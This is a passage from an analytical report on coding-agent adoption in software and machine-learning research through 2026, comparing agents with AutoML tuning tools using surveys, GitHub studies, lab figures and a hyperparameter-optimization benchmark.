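Nobody appears to have surveyed machine learning authors about coding agents, as Bouthillier and Varoquaux did about tuning. The evidence comes instead from surveys of software developers, traces that agents leave in public code, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own staff. Agents were a new product in early 2025, and by mid-2026 most professional programmers used one every day. Most of OpenAI's research staff now run several at once. There is much less evidence about university researchers.

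### What developers told surveys

Stack Overflow first asked about AI tools in its 2023 survey, when 44% of respondents used them for development. The share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Most of this use was probably completion and chat, because only 31% of respondents in 2025 used agents at work at all, including 14% who used them daily.

JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. According to its *AI Coding Agents*, 90% of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily.

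| Survey | Date | What respondents used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 2023 | Any AI tool | 44% |
| Stack Overflow | 2024 | Any AI tool | 62% |
| Stack Overflow | 2025 | Any AI tool | 79% |
| Stack Overflow | 2025 | Agents, at least occasionally | 31% |
| Stack Overflow | 2025 | Agents, daily | 14% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Agents, at least weekly | 90% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Agents, daily | 68% |

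Daily use of agents rose from 14% to 68% in about a year. Differences between the surveys probably can't explain such a large increase, but they do make its exact size uncertain. Stack Overflow's figures include some students and hobbyists, while JetBrains counts only professionals and weights their answers to match its estimates of the world's developers. Some developers may also have become agent users only because their completion tool added an agent mode.

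Stack Overflow's survey also shrank, from about 89,000 respondents in 2023 to about 49,000 in 2025. Some programmers may have stopped responding because they now ask chatbots instead of using the site, in which case the later figures for AI use are too low.

JetBrains' 90% is hard to reconcile with SlashData's finding that 49% of developers use AI to generate code. The two firms may have surveyed different kinds of developers, or SlashData's question may have been narrower, since people also use agents to explain code and track down bugs. JetBrains sells AI tools and builds other companies' agents into its editors, so it has some interest in a high number.

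Its figures for individual products show how quickly developers changed tools. The share of developers using Claude Code rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July, and the share using Codex rose from 3% to 16%. Over the same months, Cursor, a code editor built around AI, fell from 18% to 12%. GitHub Copilot, the leading product when assistants mainly completed code, fell from 29% to 21% in a year. Nearly a third of developers now use Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool.

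JetBrains counts AI and machine learning engineers, data scientists and data analysts among the professional developers it surveyed, but gives no separate figures for them. About 90% of the sample were ordinary software developers, and five other job groups made up the rest. The headline figure could therefore be near 90% even if most machine learning engineers had never used an agent, though that is very unlikely.

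### Traces in public code

Coding agents leave traces in the projects they work on, so researchers can count the projects that use them without surveying developers. *Agentic Much?*, by Robbes and colleagues, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of more than 50 agents.

Coding agents can leave signs of their use in a project's files and history. Many read standing instructions from a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where programmers explain how to build and test the code and which conventions to follow. Other agents keep their settings in a folder with a recognizable name. When an agent saves a set of changes, known as a commit, it often lists itself as co-author. When it proposes changes for a person to merge, it often works on a branch (a separate line of changes) whose name starts with the product's name.

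A search for coding agent activity needs to cover several kinds of sign because different products leave different ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) counted these signs on GitHub in October 2025 for *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. An Anthropic address appeared on about 2.7 million commits, while the equivalent address for OpenAI's Codex appeared on 305. Searching only commits would have suggested that almost nobody used Codex, but there were about 2.1 million matches for branches with names beginning "codex/".

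On 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the 128,018 projects contained agent files. Of the remaining projects, 11.5% had commits by agents, so 22.2% of all the projects had one or the other. In an earlier count, the same group found adoption of between 15% and 20% in 2025, when most of the products were less than a year old.

These were mostly established projects, whose programmers had formed their working habits before agents existed. For *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in early April on projects that began after 29 August 2025. New projects needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars (GitHub's version of a "like") to be included. The researchers also searched the older projects again.

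| | Older projects | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 127,670 | 12,794 |
| Agent files in the project | 12.3% | 48.2% |
| Agent files only on the project's ignore list | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Agent commits but no sign of agent files | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Low estimate of adoption (sum of the three rows above) | 26.5% | 71.8% |
| High estimate of adoption | 32.9% | 76.1% |

The ignore list names files that programmers want to keep out of the shared project. A programmer who adds an agent's files to the list still reveals that the files exist.

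The share of projects with agent commits alone is the same in both groups, so the whole difference between 26.5% and 71.8% comes from agent-related files. People who started a project in late 2025 or after were far more likely to write instructions for an agent, or at least to prepare the project for one. This suggests they planned to use it regularly.

The high estimate tries to allow for hidden use. Let N be the number of projects, F the number with agent files (shared or ignored), and C the number with agent commits but no such files. Let p be the share of the F projects that also have visible agent commits. Then

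> low estimate = (F + C) / N
>
> high estimate = (F + C/p) / N

In the new projects, F is 7,680, C is 1,510 and p is 73%. If agent commits are visible in 73% of the projects that use agents, the 1,510 found through commits alone represent about 2,062 projects that use agents. Adding these to the 7,680 gives 9,742, or 76.1% of the new projects.

The correction assumes that agent commits are as easy to see in projects without agent files as in projects with them. They may well be harder to see, because someone who keeps an agent's files out of a project may also turn off its credit lines. In that case, even the high estimate is too low. But some of the 27% of projects with files and no visible agent commits may belong to people who set up an agent and then didn't use it, in which case the correction adds too many projects.

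### How much of the work in these projects

A project counts as an adopter if it has even one agent file, so Robbes and colleagues also measured the share of each project's commits made with an agent's help. Among projects with visible agent commits, the median share was close to 30% in new projects and about 10% in older ones. In a quarter of these new projects, the share was around 75% or more.

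They call use "pervasive" when agents helped with over 20% of commits. When their figures for the different kinds of adopter are combined, about 27% of all new projects reached that level, compared with about 5% of older ones. So agents did a substantial part of the visible work in roughly a quarter of new projects, though 72% had adopted them in some form.

For comparison, Robbes and colleagues cite a study of CodeCompose, a completion tool that Meta built for its own programmers. The programmers accepted 22% of its suggestions, and it produced 8% of the company's code. That share of code isn't equivalent to a measure based on commits credited to agents, since a person may have written most of such a commit. Still, completion tools could be very common in a company while writing only a small part of its code.

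Adoption was still rising during the months the second study covers. Of the youngest new projects, 72% had agent files, compared with 44% of those about six months old. Older projects have had more time to pick up an agent, so the difference probably reflects when the projects started. The low estimate for the older set also rose quickly, from 22.2% to 26.5% in about six weeks.

### What the GitHub counts miss

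The GitHub studies don't show how far assistants had spread by 2023 or 2024, because completion and chat leave no traces. Before agents, researchers studying AI's effect on public code could do little better than compare code from before and after Copilot's release.

The studies also miss some agent use. Users can turn off credit lines or change the prefix that Codex gives to branches. Someone who runs Codex on a laptop and commits the results themselves might leave no trace. The list of signs goes out of date as new products appear, and Robbes and colleagues have asked other researchers to help maintain it.

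Other problems push the estimates up. Adoption is measured per project, so a project counts the same whether one contributor uses an agent or fifty do. This matters most for the older projects, where 22% of those with the most contributors had agent files and 11% of those with the fewest did.

The entry rules for new projects probably inflate the 72% as well. Projects had at most about seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which is easier with an agent writing code. If half of all new projects used agents, and 40% of those reached the threshold in time but only 20% of the others did, two-thirds of the new projects in the sample would be agent users. The real proportions are unknown, but the bias is almost certainly upward.

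The new projects were also an unusual group. The vast majority of their topic labels related to AI, especially to building or extending agents, and people who write software for Claude Code are likely to use it themselves.

However, projects with AI topics aren't necessarily machine learning research. The code for a research paper is often a small project, with few commits or stars, that one student uploads when the paper comes out. Three-quarters of the AutoML projects that Majidi and colleagues found had fewer than 65 changes, so they would have been too small for the sample of new projects. The GitHub studies are good evidence that agents spread very fast among open-source developers, but only indirect evidence about researchers.

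### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on a frontier lab's own staff. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day.

OpenAI calculates these amounts, which are not bills, by valuing the tokens (word fragments) that its models process for a researcher at the price an outside customer would pay.

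Use was very uneven. If everyone in the bottom half used at most $600 a day and everyone in the top tenth used at least $7,000, the top tenth used more than twice as much as the whole bottom half. An average over all staff would therefore mostly describe a small group of heavy users, and the median better describes an ordinary researcher's use.

OpenAI also measured agents' total running time. By mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (each is eight hours of one agent running) for every workday of human labor. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

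OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures for October:

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at customer prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The heaviest users reached about $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

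On an average day, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's count includes subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to handle part of a job. So a researcher who gives one agent a big task can reach four without starting or closely watching four separate pieces of work.

The median researcher's use, measured in dollars, quadrupled in about two months. This fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. But running time less than doubled over the same period, so growth looks much faster in dollars than in hours.

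Three things could explain this. The dollar figures are for the median researcher and the hours are an average, so they would diverge if ordinary users were increasing their use faster than heavy users. Researchers may also have switched to newer, more expensive models, or their agents may have processed more text per hour. Only the first explanation would mean that use had spread more widely among the staff.

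OpenAI's paper on Codex reports a fiftyfold rise in the median researcher's output tokens, the text the model writes. Token counts have the advantage of not depending on price, but a wordier model produces more tokens for the same task. The rise is large partly because usage started very low. Someone who went from asking an agent for one small script a week to using it all day could easily show a fiftyfold increase.

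Agents also spread to the company's other departments, though total use grew faster in research. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the business staff's work with Codex.

### What these figures can show about researchers

OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. Infrastructure engineers may use agents more than scientists do, and managers less, so figures for scientists alone could be higher or lower than the published figures. The published figures also miss some use, because OpenAI's tools change faster than its tracking does.

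The Rundown AI points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish. An agent that spends a night failing to fix a bug adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night on a successful experiment. The Rundown AI also notes that the dollar figures don't show what the computing costs OpenAI. OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed, but the success rate depends on which tasks people give them.

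Unlike most researchers, OpenAI's staff get the company's newest models and presumably don't pay for them. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher's use over 21 working days would cost an outside customer about $50,000, around 250 times the $200 monthly subscription in the invented laboratory described earlier. The real gap is smaller because a $200 subscription can buy more than $200 worth of tokens, but a university group could not match this use at list prices.

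None of this casts doubt on the growth. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, described 2026 as the year this way of working took off at OpenAI and for nearly everyone else. The JetBrains survey and the GitHub counts, which don't depend on OpenAI's data, show the same timing.

### Anthropic and Google

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Anthropic weights each task by the working time people put into that kind of work.

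This is a stricter test than whether researchers use the tool. Someone who had Claude open all day but asked it only for small, specific edits would add nothing to the 26%. A company where everyone used agents daily could score close to zero, which may be why Anthropic's score was low in February. One weakness of the figure is that some of the ratings behind it come from Claude.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents ran for three times as many hours as its people worked. The two numbers come from different labs, but they are compatible. Agents can run for far more hours than people and still lead only a minority of the work, because they run in parallel and may spend many of those hours on jobs that a person has split up and directed.

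Google doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for its researchers. Its best-known statistic covers the whole company and dates from October 2024, before agents became common. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That share doesn't measure how many people used the tools or what they used them for.

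### University researchers

Agents are less common among academics than among professional developers. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 28% of academic researchers used agents daily. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots but only 20% had adopted agents.

The gap between 81% and 20% is partly due to wording, since trying a chatbot once counts toward the first figure, while "adopting" an agent implies continued use. Agents also require more from the user than chatbots do, because a coding agent is most useful to someone who already has a code base and can judge changes to it. Many social scientists write some code for statistics, and others write none.

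This may also explain why Stack Overflow found more agent users among academics than Anthropic did among social scientists. Academics who answer a survey on a programming site probably write more code than most academics. That makes them a better stand-in for machine learning researchers, although they come from every discipline.

There seems to be no representative survey of agent use among machine learning authors, so the best available guess comes from data on academics and professional developers. If machine learning authors used agents as much as the academics in Stack Overflow's survey, about 28% would have used them daily in the spring of 2026. If they used agents as much as the professional developers in JetBrains' data, about 68% would have done so by the summer. The true share was probably between the two, and perhaps nearer the higher figure, because most machine learning research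 involves writing code and many authors work in companies.

Even the lower figure is about four times the 6% or 7% of papers that used advanced tuning methods in the 2020 author survey. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figures are shares of papers and these are shares of people. A researcher who uses an agent every day might still write a paper's central code by hand, and one who never uses an agent might have a co-author who does.

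Repeating the 2020 survey could settle much of this, but each author would need to answer questions about one particular paper, including whether an agent wrote the training code, launched the runs or chose the hyperparameters. Researchers could then compare agents and search tools using the same people's answers about the same papers.

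## Which research work did each automate, and does that explain the gap?

AutoML tools automated a small part of machine learning research quite thoroughly, while coding agents do some of the work in nearly every part of it, though less reliably. Comparing the two requires a list of researchers' tasks, and the one in the US government's O*NET database is too coarse. Its first task for computer and information research scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software," could describe almost all of their work.

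Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for frontier labs. Its six phases are deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analyzing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI divides these phases into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person remains mostly in charge. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves the result.

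Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls its ratings quite subjective. The six phases are still convenient for comparing the tools. The last two columns below are a rough placement, not Epoch AI's ratings.

| Phase | In the student's optimizer project | AutoML tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing to test a new optimizer | Nothing | Very little |
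| Design | Working out the algebra, choosing the network and settings | Proposes settings, or sometimes a network | Helps to develop ideas and specifications |
| Build | Writing the optimizer and training script | Usually nothing | Writes and debugs code |
| Run | Launching trials and watching for failures | Launches trials and ends poor ones early | Launches, watches and repairs runs |
| Analyze | Comparing the two optimizers | Ranks trials by one score | Plots results and helps to interpret them |
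| Communicate | Writing the paper | Nothing | Drafts text and figures |

### How much of a project AutoML covered

A search tool can start only when the code, the data and the score already exist. It automates a small part of each of three Epoch AI phases. For example, it can rank 60 trials by validation error, but it can't detect that the validation images include copies of the training images.

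Tuning probably took up little of a researcher's time. Authors in the 2020 survey typically trained fewer than 50 models while tuning. If each run needed ten minutes of attention, as in the earlier cost example, 50 runs would take a little over eight hours. That is about 1% of the 680 hours one person would spend on a paper in four months of full-time work. Running 50 trials for the new method and 50 for each of four baselines would take about 42 hours, or 6%. These figures are guesses, and a researcher whose model kept failing to train could spend far longer. They also leave out the time spent waiting for runs, when the researcher can do something else.

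AutoML may have covered more of data scientists' work than of researchers', because the products sold to data scientists often build the model's input features as well as choosing the model. But most data scientists in Kaggle's 2019 survey also had to analyze and understand data, and AutoML tools do little of that.

AutoML highly automated the part of research it covered years before coding agents existed. A researcher could start a Bayesian search in the evening and have a ranked list of settings by morning. That level of automation would rate a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and arguably a 5. Most researchers still did not use AutoML, so automating a task well was evidently not enough to make a tool popular.

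### What researchers hand to agents

For its September report, OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy to sort the tokens that its researchers' agents produced. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, use had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of tokens.

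Planning's small share of the tokens probably does reflect how little of it researchers hand over to agents, since OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The share alone would be weak evidence, because token counts are a poor measure of how much each kind of work matters. An agent may write thousands of lines to build a data pipeline, while a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, so planning would have a small share even if agents did a lot of it.

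Like the token counts, a drop in requests to colleagues reflects the growth in technical help from coding agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. An AutoML tool could hardly have had this effect, because it needs a score to guide its search and a broken experiment doesn't return a useful one.

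Academic scientists use AI for a different mix of work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. The sample covers seven fields, including computer science, and only records conversations with ChatGPT, so it is limited evidence about coding agents in machine learning. It does suggest that people use a general tool for the work they already do, such as coding at OpenAI or working on papers at a university.

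The researchers in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that near-term automation would focus on code.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in. It groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed, which is itself an estimate. The Rundown AI gives the figures:

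| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models probably explain some of the increase, but researchers also changed which tasks they handed over. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks to 72%, the rate rises to 46% with no change in the agents. A shift that large within one time band seems unlikely, and OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating higher-level work over time, which would tend to lower the success rate. Still, the published rates don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of different tasks.

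Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A researcher who mostly monitors runs could reasonably find agents dependable, while a colleague who writes serving code sees three in four attempts fail.

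In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If both reports counted tasks in the same way, agents would have succeeded on more than 26% of these tasks when people could intervene, compared with March's unassisted rate of 13%. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was uncertain, so the figures describe tasks with a fairly clear result. Agents may do worse on work where success is hard to define.

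Models look more capable on benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could do benchmark tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. The result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35%, since the models and tasks differ, but Epoch AI gives a reason to expect a gap. Benchmark tasks tend to have a clear criterion for success, whereas a researcher may be coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no such criterion.

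The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop" (careless machine-made work). They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said Codex had helped to produce key insights for the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. So the agents' role in planning, which was small in August, may grow.

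### What it means for Claude to lead the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, using a definition of "led" that closely matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In one case that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer to make one decision, whether to deploy it.

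Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of three measures for the public, alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates its computing power. In simplified form, the first measure is

> share led by AI = (human working time on tasks that AI leads) / (human working time on all tasks)

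The measured share of work that Claude leads depends heavily on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, including 10 on debugging, and Claude takes over the debugging, which then takes people one hour to supervise. Claude leads 25% of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only about 3% (1 hour out of 31) if they are weighted by the new ones. Weights that follow people's current hours would therefore understate how much of the old job AI had taken over. Fixed weights would avoid this, but would gradually stop describing what people do.

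For the other 74% of tasks, an agent might still have written most of the code while a person directed each step, which would be level 3. OpenAI's success rates can't be used to check Anthropic's 26%, because they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

### Does breadth explain the gap?

A coding agent can help with most phases of research, so a researcher has a reason to use it nearly every day. The student with the new optimizer could use one to write the script in January, find out why a run crashed in February and draw the plots in March. A search tool would be useful for perhaps a week of that time. This difference alone would produce a large gap in weekly or daily use, even if researchers liked both tools equally.

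The number of phases a tool covers matters less than how many hours the covered work takes. GitHub Copilot became popular when it did little more than complete code, a single phase that takes up much of a programmer's day. Broader AutoML tools were not more popular than narrow ones. In Kaggle's 2019 survey, fewer respondents automated the full pipeline than automated tuning or the choice of model. A tool for the full pipeline has to suit every part of the user's problem, and many problems are unusual in at least one respect.

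Breadth can't explain the whole gap, because the gap remains even among researchers who had tuning to do, a task AutoML was built for. In the 2020 author survey, fewer than one in ten of the papers that involved tuning used a method more advanced than grid or random search.

### Effort, cost and control

Setup effort is a plausible reason for the gap, and it matters more for a tool that people seldom use. In the earlier example, a beginner lost 5.5 hours by using a search tool on the first project and then saved 1.5 hours on each later one. The beginner would recover the lost time on the fifth project, which comes in the third year for a student who writes two papers a year. If a coding agent also took a full day to learn but saved 15 minutes every working day, the user would recover that day in 32 working days. (Whether agents save time at all is a separate question.) This makes it hard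 to separate the effect of setup effort from the effect of how wide a range of work a tool covers. Programmers do put work into setting up agents, since nearly half of new GitHub projects contain instruction files for them, but they can use the same file for every later task in the project.

Habit and reviewers' expectations probably contributed to researchers' preference for grid search over random search. Effort doesn't explain it, because the two are about equally easy to write.

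Computing cost is also a good explanation for only some researchers. At the prices in the earlier example, a search of 60 two-day runs would cost as much as 29 months of a $200-a-month agent subscription. With the student's two-hour runs, the same search would cost slightly more than one month's subscription. A search also uses processors that the student needs for other experiments, whereas the language model behind an agent runs on its vendor's machines.

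But people tuned by hand even when computing cost almost nothing. In Lee's study of OpenML, where runs were often very short, manual sequences outnumbered automated ones by about ten to one. The ratio may be different for researchers, but it shows that low cost alone doesn't lead people to automate. A high price also didn't stop people from using agents where someone else paid. At OpenAI, a day of the median researcher's agent use in October was worth as much as ten of the student's searches.

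It is harder to tell whether a wish for control explains the gap. Some researchers tuned by hand because they wanted to understand their model, and several AutoML users went back to manual work to regain control. But agents also take control away. A researcher who accepts several hundred lines from an agent may understand the code less well than if they had written it, and complaints about slop show that researchers notice the problem. Agents spread quickly anyway, so a wish for control is probably not enough by itself to keep people from using a tool.

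One possible explanation is that researchers will accept automation if they can correct it as it goes, which agents allow in a different way from search tools. A user can stop an agent halfway, ask why it changed a line, and tell it in plain English to try something else. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests on average, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. With most search tools, the user can change the ranges or stop the search, but the tool only reports scores, without explaining why a learning rate of 0.003 beat one of 0.01. The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that researchers put up with losing some control because agents are useful so often.

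### Employers and pretrained models

Employers may have pushed agents harder than anyone pushed AutoML, by paying for subscriptions or expecting staff to use them. Daily use was much higher among professional developers than among academics, which would fit with employers having an influence. But the two groups also differ in how much code they write, and the academics answered earlier, when use was rising fast.

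Pressure from employers is unlikely to be the main cause, at least at OpenAI. In a survey of 101 people for its November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and respondents might not make that trade in practice, but people who used agents only because a manager told them to would probably not value them so highly. Agents also spread quickly through open-source projects on GitHub, where many contributors have no employer to answer to. The evidence can't show how much employers sped up adoption by paying for agents, which could matter a lot even where nobody felt pressured.

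Pretrained models, which are networks that someone else has already trained on a large body of data, have probably also reduced the demand for tuning. A researcher who fine-tunes one, or trains it a little further on a new task, can often start from settings that its makers published. A researcher who only writes instructions for a finished language model has no learning rate to choose. This could help explain why AutoML didn't catch on later, but it explains the 2020 figures less well, because most of those authors were still tuning models. The companies that train the large models still have to choose settings for them, so some of the tuning has moved to fewer people.

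### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict that agents would spread further than AutoML, so the size of the gap doesn't distinguish between them. Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. A large lab or university could test most of the following changes on randomly chosen groups of researchers.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is a main cause |
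|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Let some researchers use agents for tuning only | Their use of agents falls close to that of search tools |
| Setup effort | Install a search tool and connect it to each project's code | Many more researchers run searches |
| Computing cost | Give free processor time for tuning only | Use of search rises most where runs are long |
| Control | Let users question and redirect a search as it runs | People who tuned by hand to learn about their model switch |
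| Employers | Give researchers the cost of a subscription in cash and let them choose | Many drop their agent and keep the money |

Without such experiments, the evidence best supports a combination of breadth and setup effort. Breadth, measured in hours of work, accounts for the gap in daily use. Setup effort helps explain why researchers who had tuning to do still avoided AutoML tools, since few of them tuned often enough to recover the time it took to learn one. Computing cost probably mattered a good deal for large models and little for small ones. The wish for control is a well-documented reason for tuning by hand, but it doesn't explain why the same profession accepted coding agents. Employer pressure has the weakest support, mostly because there is so little evidence either way.

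### What uptake leaves out

If researchers adopted agents mainly because agents help with common tasks, uptake reflects how researchers spend their time more than what holds research back. These can be very different. Suppose the student's agent writes the training script in an hour instead of two days, but the student then waits three weeks for processors. The student has used the agent heavily, but finishes the paper less than two days sooner.

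The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose along with the use of Codex and reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which could have allowed more experiments with or without agents. The drop in office-hours attendance is better evidence of faster work than the token counts are, because OpenAI describes troubleshooting as a bottleneck in its research. How much time this saved depends on whether researchers used to sit idle until someone fixed their experiment or worked on another one in the meantime.

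A tool with higher uptake can also be less useful. A researcher might spend all day using an agent to tidy plots that nobody needed, while a colleague might spend ten minutes using one to find a bug that had held up a training run for a week. Measured by hours or tokens, the first researcher would be a much heavier user.

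## Are coding agents now doing the tuning that AutoML was built for?

AutoML tools and coding agents can both tune models, so they can be compared directly on this task. In 2026 several groups gave language-model agents and classical search programs the same model to tune and the same budget. The agents did better in some of these comparisons and worse in others. The results seem to have depended on the number of tries and on whether the agent could edit the code. Nobody appears to have measured how often researchers leave their tuning to an agent.

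### Two ways for an agent to tune a model

An agent can run an AutoML tool for a researcher. The student with the new optimizer could type "tune the learning rate and weight decay with Optuna, 60 trials." Optuna's algorithm would still choose the values. The agent would only set up the search and report the result, but in the earlier example the setup took a beginner a full day.

Optuna has an official connector that lets a user ask a chat program in plain English to start a search, suggest values and plot the results. The connector dates from June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

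In the other approach, the agent trains the model, reads the result, edits the training code and trains again, without needing a search library. This is close to hand tuning, except that an agent decides what to try next. It can rewrite a layer of the network as well as change the learning rate.

### Karpathy's loop

The best-known example of the second way comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes a small project with three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the code that measures the score, and it stays fixed. The second contains a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop, and the agent may edit any of it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the researcher writes. The loop then goes as follows:

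1. The agent edits the training file.
2. The script trains the model for five minutes, not counting startup.
3. The script measures the model's bits per byte on validation text. This is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte, so lower is better.
4. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it discards the change.
5. The agent starts again, at a rate of about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

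Bits per byte doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is a fair score for comparing different designs. The five-minute limit also makes the comparison fairer, because a bigger model gets through less text in that time. Because of the limit, though, the loop finds the best model for one particular processor, so people with different machines can't compare their results.

Short runs keep the loop affordable. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, a night of 100 runs costs about $17 in processor time, plus the cost of the agent. A hundred of the student's two-hour runs would cost $400 and take one processor more than eight days.

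*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applying all 20 to a larger model cut its training time by 11%.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter argued that Bayesian optimization would have found the vast majority of the changes much faster. Karpathy disagreed, but acknowledged that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning." In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in another project. It proposed more tuning, but it also wrote new pieces of network code, which a search over preset settings could not have done. Some of these pieces helped. This round cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

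### Agents against classical search on the same task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested the critics' claim on Karpathy's own task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training script, including the number of layers, the batch sizes and four learning rates, and set a range for each. They then gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each on one processor, and repeated this with three random seeds. Each trial lasted five minutes.

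The four classical methods were random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. TPE and SMAC are both kinds of Bayesian optimization. CMA-ES draws settings at random from around a central point, then moves and reshapes that region toward the settings that did well. Two more methods were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to make the predictions inside Bayesian optimization. There were also two agents, one limited to the 14 settings and one free to rewrite the training script, and a hybrid called Centaur. The language model was Qwen3.5-27B, which is small enough to run on the same processor as the training. Ferreira and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in the code-editing agent and in Centaur.

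| Method | What it could change | Trials per seed | Trials that ran out of memory | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 340 | 17% | 0.9739 |
| Centaur, Qwen | 14 settings | 334 | 15% | 0.9763 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 317 | 11% | 0.9768 |
| Agent, Opus 4.6 | All training code | 302 | 5% | 0.9770 |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 431 | 36% | 0.9778 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 336 | 16% | 0.9785 |
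| Agent, Qwen | All training code | 324 | 12% | 0.9814 |
| LLAMBO, Qwen (two versions) | 14 settings | 496 and 629 | 48% and 61% | 0.9862 and 0.9882 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 568 | 56% | 0.9873 |
| Agent, Qwen | 14 settings | 289 | 1% | 0.9904 |

The scores and trial counts are averages over the three seeds. Methods that often ran out of memory got through more trials because out-of-memory runs crashed within 30 seconds.

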